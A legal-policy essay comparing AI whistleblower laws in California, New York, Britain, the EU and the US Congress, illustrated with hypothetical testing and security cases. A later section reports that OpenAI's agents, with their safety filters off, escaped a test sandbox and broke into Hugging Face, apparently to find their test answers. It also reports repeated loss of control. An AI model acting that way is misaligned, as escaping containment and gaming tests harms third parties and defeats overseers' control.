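Legislators don't need to know how long developers should test a model to protect people who warn that a test was too short. A danger-based law protects employees who report something they reasonably believe is dangerous, even if they can't point to a rule that forbids it. California, New York and Britain have laws of this kind, and members of Congress have proposed more. The European Union's law requires a breach but defines the term broadly.

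These laws differ so much that an employee's protection may depend on which office they work in. Suppose three testers at the company in case A, one each in San Francisco, New York and London, email their managers to say that two weeks is dangerously short. If the company fires all three, the tester in San Francisco may well have the weakest claim, although California wrote its law specifically for AI.

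### California's SB 53

SB 53's whistleblower sections apply to employees of frontier developers, which the Act defines by the computing power they use to train a model. Under section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, as FindLaw reproduces it, a developer may not punish a "covered employee" for disclosing either a breach of SB 53's transparency rules or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the information shows such a breach or danger.

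The neighbouring section, also on FindLaw, defines a catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model, or its storage or release of one, will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

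- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Even then, some risks don't count, such as those from information available elsewhere in much the same form. Under Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.2* (2025), a fall in share prices isn't property damage, so an employee can't count investors' expected losses from a scandal toward the $1 billion.

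The definition leaves out some obvious dangers. Devin Kim says he warned xAI that Grok might help people make bombs or biological weapons. If SB 53 had been in force, it might have covered his warning about biological weapons, but ordinary bombs aren't on the list. The definition would probably also exclude the danger at the company Bullock and Arnold imagined, whose model could plan crippling cyberattacks, because they put the damage at tens of millions of dollars, far below the threshold, and a person would be directing the attacks. An employee could still report that company's false statements about its tests if those statements broke SB 53's transparency rules.

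#### Who is covered

A covered employee is someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a theft of model weights that causes injury or loss of property, and a loss of control of a model that injures someone. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the definition could cover anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the few people who work on catastrophic risks. The tester in case A and the security staff in case B would probably qualify, but a product engineer who happened to find a dangerous test result might not.

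LawAI sees some benefit in the limit, because the people responsible for these risks are probably the best judges of them. That is a reasonable argument about who can interpret a test, but other employees might also notice that something has gone wrong. The limit also gives employers some influence over who is protected, since they decide each employee's responsibilities.

The section doesn't cover contractors, whom developers often hire to look for dangerous behaviour in their models. Coverage also depends on whether a company has used enough computing power to count as a frontier developer, which outsiders can't always check. In January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only companies LawAI could identify from public information as having passed that threshold. More have presumably passed it since.

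#### Who may receive the report, and what the employee can win

A covered employee may go to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists, outside safety organisations, or the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though developers must report critical safety incidents to that office.

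Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with directors every quarter. LawAI found that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to win a retaliation claim. Someone with an honest but poorly supported fear could therefore use the channel properly, have their name leak, and have no claim under this section if the company fires them.

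The remedies are fairly strong. The company faces the same heavy burden of proof as in Lawson's case, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees. A judge can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the lawsuit continues, and must consider whether the dismissal is deterring colleagues from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal. However, the state can fine an employer only $10,000 per violation, which is very little for a company with $500 million in annual revenue.

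### New York's general whistleblower law

New York's protection for warnings of danger predates its law on frontier AI. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, as published by FindLaw, applies to any employer with at least one employee. It protects someone who discloses an "activity, policy or practice" that they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The section sets no minimum number of casualties and does not limit how the danger can arise.

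New York's section expressly includes an employer's policies, which should help AI employees. Under federal law, judges must set aside complaints about lawful policy decisions unless the complaints reveal one of the listed problems. A decision to test every model for two weeks is plainly a policy, but a tester who reported it would still have to show that they reasonably believed it was dangerous.

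In 2021, the New York legislature changed the section to cover reports of either a violation or a danger, so it now protects people who report a danger that breaks no law. One aim of the change was to protect people who report violations such as tax evasion. Before then, according to a ruling published by New York Courts, judges had routinely dismissed claims by employees who reported violations that posed no specific danger to public health.

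Under New York law, former employees and individual contractors can sue. An employee can report to a supervisor or to almost any public body, including a court, a regulator, or a legislator's staff, so someone who thinks the law has a gap can tell legislators about it. The law also protects employees who object to a dangerous practice or refuse to take part in it, so a tester could refuse to sign off on a two-week test without writing to anyone outside the company.

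Before going to a public body, the employee must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. This requirement does not apply if the danger is imminent and serious, or if the supervisor already knows about the practice and won't correct it. The second exception may well cover the tester in case A, because the managers made the decision themselves. Emailing them first would still be wise, since a court might later disagree with the tester about what they knew.

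An employee who wins under New York's section can get their job back, or pay in place of it, along with lost wages and legal fees. The court can add a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful or malicious. But it can also order an employee whose claim had no basis to pay the company's legal fees. Unlike California's section, New York's doesn't require the employer to prove its defence by clear and convincing evidence. So a New York tester may find it easier than a Californian to show that a warning qualified, but harder to defeat the company's explanation for the dismissal.

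Illinois's general whistleblower statute sets a similar standard. According to LawAI, it protects any employee in the state who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public.

### Britain's protection for warnings about health and safety

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British law matters to AI researchers. Under section 43B of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, workers can disclose information if they reasonably believe that it points to a past, present or likely future danger to anyone's health or safety, and that disclosing it is in the public interest. The section lists breaches of legal obligations separately, so a danger can qualify without a breach.

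Endangering one person is enough, and that person can be anywhere in the world. The main obstacle for AI employees is the word "likely". A tester could argue that only the danger has to be likely, not the injury. Someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground has endangered the children, even if none of them is likely to pick it up. This argument is sound, but a tester who doesn't know whether the model has any dangerous capability may still be unable to show that it is likely to endanger anyone.

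The Act protects disclosures of "information", so the worker in case A should say when the tests began and ended, what they had found in earlier models, and when the company plans to release this one. An email containing only the claim that management has become reckless would provide very little information.

Britain also allows a wider choice of recipients than the American laws. Workers can tell their employer or a lawyer whose advice they are seeking. They can also tell an official body prescribed by the government for the subject, if they reasonably believe that the information is substantially true. Section 43G lets them tell others, even a newspaper, if they have already told the employer or a prescribed body, or reasonably expect punishment for doing so. They must not be acting for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. Section 43H drops the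 requirement about earlier reports when the problem is "exceptionally serious".

The Act voids any part of a contract that would prevent a protected disclosure, although a disclosure doesn't qualify if making it is a crime. It covers agency workers and some contractors as well as employees. It also makes it automatically unfair to dismiss an employee for a protected disclosure and sets no upper limit on the compensation.

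### The European Union's rules

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, but an act that is not strictly unlawful can count as a breach if it defeats the object or purpose of a rule. For example, a rule might require a company to evaluate its model before release, and the company might evaluate a weakened copy. This might comply with the rule's wording, but the evaluation would reveal little about the model that people will use.

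A law's purpose can be as debatable as the "spirit of the law" that Appleby criticised in Sagar's account of leaks. The Directive reduces this problem for employees by requiring only that they have reasonable grounds to believe their report is true.

The EU's AI Act extends the Directive to breaches of the Act itself, a change due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing other parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk systems, so an employee should confirm with a lawyer that the whistleblower provision applies before relying on it. The employee would also need to know how their country has put the Directive into national law.

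The EU's AI Act may reduce the need for a danger-based law, because it regulates some decisions that American law leaves to managers. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, and give them adequate cybersecurity. The decisions in cases A and B could therefore be lawful in California but arguably unlawful in France.

The Directive covers self-employed workers and shareholders, and protects relatives and colleagues who might suffer because of a report. It allows reports within the company or to an authority, and protects public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public. Employers who punish someone after a report have to prove that they had another reason. An authority has seven days to acknowledge a report and generally three months to give feedback. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch,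 2026) recommends the three-month deadline for AI too. David Lochridge waited more than six months to hear that OSHA hadn't started actively investigating the Titan submersible.

### The bills in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, would protect reports of an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. One of the Democrats, Chris Coons, said he had long worried about how much more technology companies know about the risks of their products than regulators do (Senator Coons's office, 2025).

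An AI violation includes any breach of federal law in developing or using AI, and any failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. An AI security vulnerability is any lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI, by theft or other means. An employee who reports a vulnerability doesn't have to show that anyone is trying to steal the model, or what a thief would do with it.

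Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about OpenAI's security would have closely fit this description. The bill covers reports to supervisors and to others "working for the employer" who can act on them, so a court might have had to decide whether that includes a board member. The bill also covers reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member of Congress, but not to the press.

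S. 1792 covers present and former employees and independent contractors. Sayidali and colleagues say a later version improves on the bill by adding contractors, but S. 1792 already includes them. The bill would leave out some people who test models for other organisations. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, give the example of an evaluator whose employer has an unpaid partnership with a developer. The evaluator might discover that the developer had misreported the results, but would not be covered without a contract with the developer.

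An employee would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to court if there was no final decision within 180 days. The remedies include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation for legal costs. A contract could not waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration. It is less clear whether back pay would include unvested shares, which could determine whether a senior employee can afford to speak. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity.

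The bill may leave another gap because it protects only a "lawful act", and the federal immunity for sharing trade secrets with officials applies only when someone is reporting a suspected violation of law. A company could argue that an employee who gave an agency secret test results about a lawful danger had acted unlawfully. The employee could answer that the company's failure to respond counts as a violation under the bill. Congress could prevent this dispute by extending the immunity to reports of danger.

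#### Where the bills stand

S. 1792 was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Coons submitted nearly identical wording as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. Submitting an amendment doesn't add it to the bill, and the official record on GovInfo describes another amendment to the same bill as only "intended to be proposed".

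By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers still had to agree on a final text. As of early December 2026, no federal whistleblower law for AI is known to have taken effect.

The Great American AI Act, a much broader bipartisan draft, has a whistleblower section. Sayidali and colleagues say that, like S. 1792, it uses a reasonable-belief standard, protects reports inside and outside the company, and bars compulsory arbitration agreements. But they consider S. 1792 the strongest of the proposals. The draft's wording could change before Congress votes on it.

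#### Whether a federal law would replace the state protections

S. 1792 has no clause that displaces state law. An employer could obey both it and New York's section 740 by not retaliating, so the state protections would probably survive. The defence bill amendment should also leave them in place if its wording is as close to S. 1792 as Sayidali and colleagues report.

A broader federal law could weaken state protections without mentioning whistleblowers. If Congress overrode SB 53's transparency rules, for example, an employee could no longer rely on a breach of those rules to claim protection. Bullock and Arnold point out that Representative Jay Obernolte, who helped introduce the House version of S. 1792, also led the push for a 2025 proposal to override state AI laws. The effect of the Great American AI Act would depend on which state laws its final text overrode and whether it exempted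 employment law.

### Cases A, B and C under each law

Each case assumes that the employee reports the concern to someone the law allows and that the company dismisses them for it. The American results also depend on how judges interpret "a substantial and specific danger", and the *Chambers* rulings suggest that they will want more than a possibility of future harm.

| Law | A: shorter tests | B: weaker security than advised | C: training a stronger model |
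|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Doubtful. The tester is probably covered, but may have no evidence that this model could cause a catastrophe. | Doubtful. The definition includes how a company stores a model, but the employee must explain how a theft could lead to one of the listed disasters. | Probably not. The definition includes developing a model, but nobody knows yet what this one will be able to do. |
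| Section 740 (New York) | Doubtful, but better than in California. The tester needs no casualty estimate, but still needs a specific danger. | Doubtful. A recent break-in would help, because it would make theft more than a theoretical possibility. | Probably not. The harm is too distant and depends on later decisions. |
| Employment Rights Act (Britain) | Doubtful. Danger to one person is enough, but the tester must reasonably believe that it is likely. | Doubtful. Poor security may make theft likely without making it likely that the thief will endanger anyone. | Probably not. The Act covers future dangers, but the employee has little evidence that this one is likely. |
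| Whistleblower Directive and AI Act (EU) | Doubtful. The tester could argue that two weeks defeats the purpose of the duty to evaluate, but the company did run tests. | Probably. The AI Act requires adequate security, and the security team's advice is evidence that the company fell short. | Doubtful. The company must reduce serious risks, but may train a stronger model while doing so. |
| S. 1792 and the defence bill amendment (proposed) | Doubtful. The tester must reasonably believe both that there is a specific danger and that two weeks of tests was an inadequate response. | Yes, most likely. A lapse that could allow theft is enough, even without evidence of a wider danger. | Doubtful. The company may have failed to respond to a danger from its current model, but the next model's dangers are speculative. |
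| Great American AI Act (draft) | Unclear. The result depends on whether the final wording covers a danger that breaks no law. | Unclear. A separate provision on security, like the one in S. 1792, would help. | Unclear. Even a danger-based provision might exclude a model that the company is still training. |

In case A, all three danger-based laws would probably protect a report of a test result that revealed a particular dangerous capability. But the company cut the tests that might have produced such a result.

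The employee in case C should focus the warning on the current model. Safety staff say its safeguards are inadequate, and the company may already have released it. If the employee can show how someone could get around those safeguards and what harm would follow, the warning is about a present danger. Such a warning would be less useful as an argument against training the next model, but safer for the employee to make.

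### How serious the danger should be

The main complaint about SB 53 is that its threshold for harm is too high. Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* also calls the law's limits on who is covered unprecedented. LawAI expects the threshold to discourage employees from reporting, because they can't easily estimate how much harm a new risk might cause. For example, a tester may discover that a model gives good advice on making nerve gas without knowing whether an attack would injure forty people or sixty.

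A judge might be lenient, since the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the threshold is met. But the employee must decide whether to report before any judge is involved, so a statutory requirement that looks precise may be no clearer to them than a phrase like "substantial danger".

The threshold can also give strange results. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of causing an incident that kills 30 people, and another has a 1% chance of causing one that kills 1,000. The first model has the higher expected death toll, 27 compared with 10, but under SB 53 an employee might be able to report only the second as a catastrophic risk. LawAI adds that a model that killed hundreds of people at different times and in different ways might not qualify, because the deaths wouldn't come from a single incident.

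Ganz and Koch recommend New York's standard, with something like SB 53's casualty threshold as a fallback. Either way, they would leave out the list of ways the harm must happen. This seems right, since the worst danger from a new technology may be one the legislature didn't think of.

Sayidali and colleagues defend the phrase "substantial and specific" by pointing out that courts haven't read it as requiring a catastrophe. Teresa Chambers, for example, won with a warning about traffic accidents. But courts have been stricter about how likely and how soon the harm must be than about its size, and warnings about AI tend to be weakest on likelihood and timing. Bullock and Arnold accept that S. 1792 probably wouldn't protect warnings of highly speculative harm. Legislators who wanted to protect a warning about a small chance of an enormous disaster would probably have to tell judges to consider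 severity and likelihood together.

#### The company's response

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond" from S. 1792. They argue that the phrase would require an employee to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that the company could point to almost any response as a defence. They also say that no other federal whistleblower law has this requirement.

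The objection somewhat overstates the burden, because the bill protects an employee who reasonably believes that the company failed to respond, even if that belief is wrong. But it is still a good objection, because an employee who reports a danger the day they discover it may have no reason to think the company has failed to respond, since it hasn't had time. A careful lawyer might advise them to report the danger, wait, and report it again if the company doesn't respond.

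The wording would also bring back the question of whether the managers handled the danger properly, which *Chambers* allowed judges to avoid. The tester and the managers in case A disagree on that question.

### Whether reports to the press should count

Gitau and colleagues also want S. 1792 to protect some public disclosures. An employee could go public if an earlier report had produced no adequate action, or if they reasonably believed either that the danger was imminent and serious or that reporting through the usual channels would be futile or lead to retaliation. The protection would still not cover classified information.

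In the same month, Ganz and Koch advised against such protection in the United States because it would be unprecedented there, although both had also worked on the other proposal. Their caution may be politically sensible, but there is more precedent than they suggest. Chambers gave her warning to a *Washington Post* reporter, and a federal court protected part of it. Her case shows that American law can protect a report to a newspaper, though she worked for the government and Congress might not give private employees the same right.

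The best argument for including the press among the permitted recipients of warnings is that the current recipients may be unable to help. LawAI points out that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company hasn't broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. An employee's fully protected report could therefore go to an official who agrees with it but has no power to act.

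The best argument against protecting disclosures to the press is the need for secrecy. An agency that receives too much information can keep it confidential, but a newspaper can't take back an article that explains how to get around a model's safeguards. Reports to legislators are a reasonable compromise in many cases, because legislators can hold hearings and change the law without publishing the employee's documents. New York already protects reports to legislators, and S. 1792 would protect reports to members of Congress.

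If Congress did protect public disclosure, it would do better to copy Britain's conditions than those Gitau and colleagues propose. They would make an exception for employees who reasonably expect retaliation. Many employees could meet that condition, so the exception might allow them to go straight to the press with a minor concern. Britain has a similar exception but also requires the disclosure to be reasonable in all the circumstances, so a tribunal can consider how serious the danger was, who received the information, and whether the employee could have told fewer people.

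### Whether a low threshold would protect ordinary disagreement

Employers may fear that a law protecting warnings of danger would turn every argument about safety into a potential lawsuit. A manager who opposes a product for commercial reasons can usually think of some way it might hurt someone. If the law protected any mention of danger, the manager could become harder to fire by describing that risk in an email.

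The requirement of a specific danger should exclude most such emails, and would probably have excluded Grace Pierce's objection to saccharin. In case A, it would exclude a tester who writes only that two weeks feels too short, but not necessarily one who gives evidence that short tests missed serious flaws in earlier models.

Protecting employees who warn of danger leaves the release decision with managers. Bullock and Arnold emphasise that S. 1792 would not delay a release or require any safety measure. The company could reject a warning and carry on, as long as it didn't punish the employee who wrote it. This answers much of the worry that employees would overrule managers.

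Ganz and Koch's proposal doesn't fully answer the worry about lawsuits. Safety staff raise concerns as part of their job, and Ganz and Koch think the law should protect them when they do. They also want courts to presume that any punishment within 90 days of a protected report is retaliation, unless the employer can show otherwise. Each idea is reasonable by itself, but together they would keep a researcher who made a qualifying report every three months under the presumption almost all the time. The company would have to rebut it whenever it wanted to dismiss the researcher for poor work. Legislators who lower the danger threshold might therefore leave out the presumption, especially since S. 1792 already gives employers a heavy burden of proof.

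Another approach is to protect employees who report that a company has broken its own safety rules. Luskin argues that S. 1792 should cover this. A judge could compare what the company wrote with what it did, without estimating how dangerous the model was. This protection wouldn't help the tester in case A, whose company never promised eight weeks of tests, and it might encourage companies to write vaguer rules. But many developers have already published detailed commitments, and breaking one may be unlawful even without a new whistleblower law.

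## How promises and general laws can make a reckless decision unlawful

A developer that publishes a promise about testing may legally have to keep it, and older laws against deceiving people and endangering the public also apply to AI companies. If an employee can connect a dangerous decision to one of these laws, they are reporting a suspected violation as well as a danger. In California, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code may then protect them, even if the company calls the dispute a disagreement about schedules.

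### Safety frameworks under SB 53

Most of SB 53 concerns what developers publish rather than how they build models. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, reviews the risk before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and protects unreleased weights from theft.

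The company chooses what to write about each subject. It could promise two weeks of testing, or eight, or only that it will test until its managers are satisfied. Once the company publishes its commitments, it must follow them. The law firm ZwillGen puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million per violation.

The company can also revise its framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. So a tester who notices that the company has dropped a promised test may not know whether managers are breaking the framework or have already rewritten it. It is unclear which version binds the company until the new one is published.

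A company that quietly drops a test takes a legal risk when it next releases a model, because it must then summarise its risk assessments, their results and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It has to admit that it skipped the test, stay vague, or lie. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they followed their frameworks. The law makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would probably protect a spokesperson who honestly misread a test log, but not an executive who knew the test had been skipped.

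An early dispute over these duties began in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this model couldn't do. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

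An employee who had reported the missing safeguards would have had a good argument for protection even if OpenAI is right about what it meant, because the legal duty was real and OpenAI itself found the wording unclear. A court reinstated Manuel Contreras's verdict even though he had misread California's Equal Pay Act.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the companies agreed to set up internal controls and oversight teams, bring in outside auditors, and let a separate independent committee examine the auditors' findings. Koch and his co-authors note that Trump called the commitments "morally binding".

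An employee who reveals that a company has broken a morally binding promise is reporting wrongdoing. But no statute backs the accord, so a report that the company never hired an auditor would fail under section 1102.5 for the same reason as a report that testing was too short. Congress didn't seem about to pass such a statute. Lau and colleagues report that in the same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

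The accord could still matter legally if a company falsely claimed to have kept it. Suppose a developer announces that independent auditors have examined its newest model, as it promised at the White House, but an employee knows that the auditors saw only an older one. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so the announcement might break California law, even though skipping the audit and saying nothing would not have.

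### What companies tell customers and investors

A company can often sell a risky product lawfully, but consumer protection laws forbid it from calling the product thoroughly tested if it wasn't. Florida relied partly on such a law when it sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General accuses Altman of "reckless and willful conduct" and calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance.

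Some of Florida's allegations closely resemble case A. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* describes an allegation that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o for one week, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. In 2024, this would have looked like a lost argument about a schedule. Two years later, Florida is using the same decision to argue that OpenAI broke the law. The staff could hardly have predicted the lawsuit, and the court may still reject the state's argument.

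An employee's warning can become evidence under a general law even if the warning mentioned no law. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* describes a case against Meta in which a New Mexico jury saw employee warnings that the company had disregarded. A California jury that saw similar evidence of what Meta knew awarded punitive damages. Such verdicts may eventually vindicate an employee, but they don't help much if the company fired the employee years before anyone sued.

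Companies that want to raise money also must not mislead investors about important facts. This will matter more as frontier developers sell shares to the public. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) described OpenAI as "IPO-bound" in August. Anthropic has already filed to go public, and its November filing warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

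That warning is little help to an employee who thinks Anthropic is reckless. A company that has told investors about a danger, however large, has a good defense against a claim that it hid the danger from them. Securities law would help an employee more if their company told investors that its models "could" escape when managers knew they already had.

A company's agreements with its staff can themselves break the law. In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI employees had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about the company's agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get OpenAI's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to whistleblower awards. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing reports to the SEC about possible securities violations. The employees were worried about the dangers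 of AI, but they could complain about the agreements without proving that any model was dangerous. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the company had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to their test.

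Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarises allegations that about 700 AI agents took part in the intrusion over roughly two and a half days. An agent is an AI system that can use tools and carry out tasks with little human direction. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The company detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help.

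SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report the attack to the state. According to KQED, developers have to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has a narrower exclusion. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, unless this happens in a test designed to make it do so. OpenAI's test was designed to make models hack, not escape, so the exclusion may not apply. But developers have to report such deception only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so OpenAI could plausibly have thought it had nothing to report.

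### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He relied on two general laws much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law, which Devin Kim's lawyers also cite against xAI, covers practices that have little to do with competition. The law of public nuisance protects rights that a community or a large number of people share.

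#### The statements that California calls misleading

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to stop them from breaking out. OpenAI also allegedly said that it kept its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint alleges that OpenAI was breaking its own internal policies and that, in the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had already left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

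Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. This would show deception only if OpenAI had implied that there were no others. The company might have left out incidents it considered trivial. Bonta complains that he can't check, because OpenAI has refused to give him detailed information about all of them.

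#### Why California calls the testing a nuisance

If a factory's smoke drifts over a town, the town may be able to stop the smoke as a public nuisance even if no rule limits how much the factory can emit. Bonta argues similarly that OpenAI's experiments endanger almost anyone who uses a computer connected to the internet, and that governments, businesses and members of the public have to pay to protect themselves from tests they had no part in. He lists other alleged attacks, including some on foreign government databases that hold health information, to show that Hugging Face wasn't an isolated case.

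The nuisance claim looks harder to win than the claim about misleading statements. OpenAI's agents damaged a fairly small number of organisations, and most of the public has so far faced only a risk, so a judge may doubt that the agents interfered with a right shared by the public. The tests are also useful, because a developer can't learn how well a model hacks without letting it try. Bonta can answer that he objects to the weak containment and monitoring, and that OpenAI could have run the same tests more securely.

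#### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for recognising when agents disobey instructions. He also said OpenAI would keep working with Bonta's office.

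If other labs contain their models no better, that is some evidence that OpenAI wasn't unusually careless. But the argument is awkward for a company accused of ignoring a foreseeable danger, because OpenAI presumably knew about a challenge that every lab has identified. It also doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI told the public the problem was under control.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and end the alleged nuisance. He is also asking for restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each of the two OpenAI defendants for each proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November. As of early December, no ruling seems to be public.

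### What an employee could have believed in June 2026

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives about monitoring. Suppose an engineer there had given a similar warning in June 2026, emailing a manager to say that the test environment was too weak, and had been fired for it. Could the engineer reasonably have believed that OpenAI was breaking the law?

California's lawsuit is some evidence that they could, since the state's lawyers think OpenAI broke it. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that fifteen state attorneys general had already written in August that OpenAI might have violated state and federal law. But all these lawyers knew about the attack, so a court would still have to decide what someone with the engineer's information could have believed in June.

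If the engineer wrote only that the models might get out, the claim would probably fail, because the engineer would have predicted harm without disclosing a violation. xAI could answer Devin Kim's warnings about Grok the same way. The engineer could argue that the testing was already a public nuisance, but before the attack this would have been an ambitious legal theory. Few engineers have heard of public nuisance, and a theory that a lawyer thinks of after the dismissal is poor evidence of what the engineer believed when they sent the email.

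The claim would be much stronger if the engineer had compared the monitoring with OpenAI's public assurances. Someone who knew that nobody was watching some of the tests, and had read OpenAI's assurance that it watched them constantly, could reasonably have thought the company was deceiving its customers, whether or not a model ever escaped.

The engineer would also have had a good claim if they had reported seeing agents use another organisation's computers without permission. The report would have been about something that had already happened, and most people know that breaking into computers can be a crime. Prosecutors might have been unable to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the agents to do this, but an engineer could reasonably not know that prosecutors had to prove intent.

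A breach of the published safety framework would also have been enough, and SB 53's whistleblower sections might then have covered the engineer. A breach of an unpublished policy would have been enough only if the framework promised to follow that policy. Two engineers with the same fear and the same evidence about the test environment could therefore have had different protection because only one had read the commitments on the company's website.

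### Case A with a promise of eight weeks

Suppose the company in case A had published a promise to test every new model for eight weeks, then tested this one for two. It would have broken its promise, but the legal effect would depend on where it had made that promise.

| Where the company made the promise | Likely legal effect of testing for two weeks | What the tester should report |
|---|---|---|
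| Its safety framework under SB 53 | A violation, unless the company has revised the framework | The promise, and the dates on which tests began and ended |
| Advertising or a web page for customers | Possibly deceptive, especially if the company kept repeating the promise after cutting the tests | The promise, and the date on which managers decided not to keep it |
| A document for investors | Possibly securities fraud, if the promise mattered to investors and managers knew it was false | The promise, and evidence of who knew |
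| A voluntary pledge such as the White House accord | Probably none, unless the company falsely claims to have kept the pledge | Any false claim about keeping it |

If the developer promised eight weeks of testing in its framework, stopping after two breaks that promise, even if managers are right that two weeks of good automated tests are enough. The tester needs to give California's Attorney General only the public framework and two dates.

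Careful wording could still defeat the report. If the framework says that the company "typically" tests for eight weeks, managers can call this model an exception. They might also count six weeks of monitoring after the release as testing. The tester could still have protection if they reasonably disagreed, but the state would find it harder to prove a violation.

The company can also fix the violation without making the model any safer. It could publish a new framework that promises two weeks of testing and justify the change by saying its automated tools are now faster. The tester who reported the earlier breach should keep their protection, because it depends on what they reasonably believed when they reported it. But when the company tests its next model for two weeks, a tester who objects will be in the same position as the tester in the original case A.

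### Why protection should not depend on company policy

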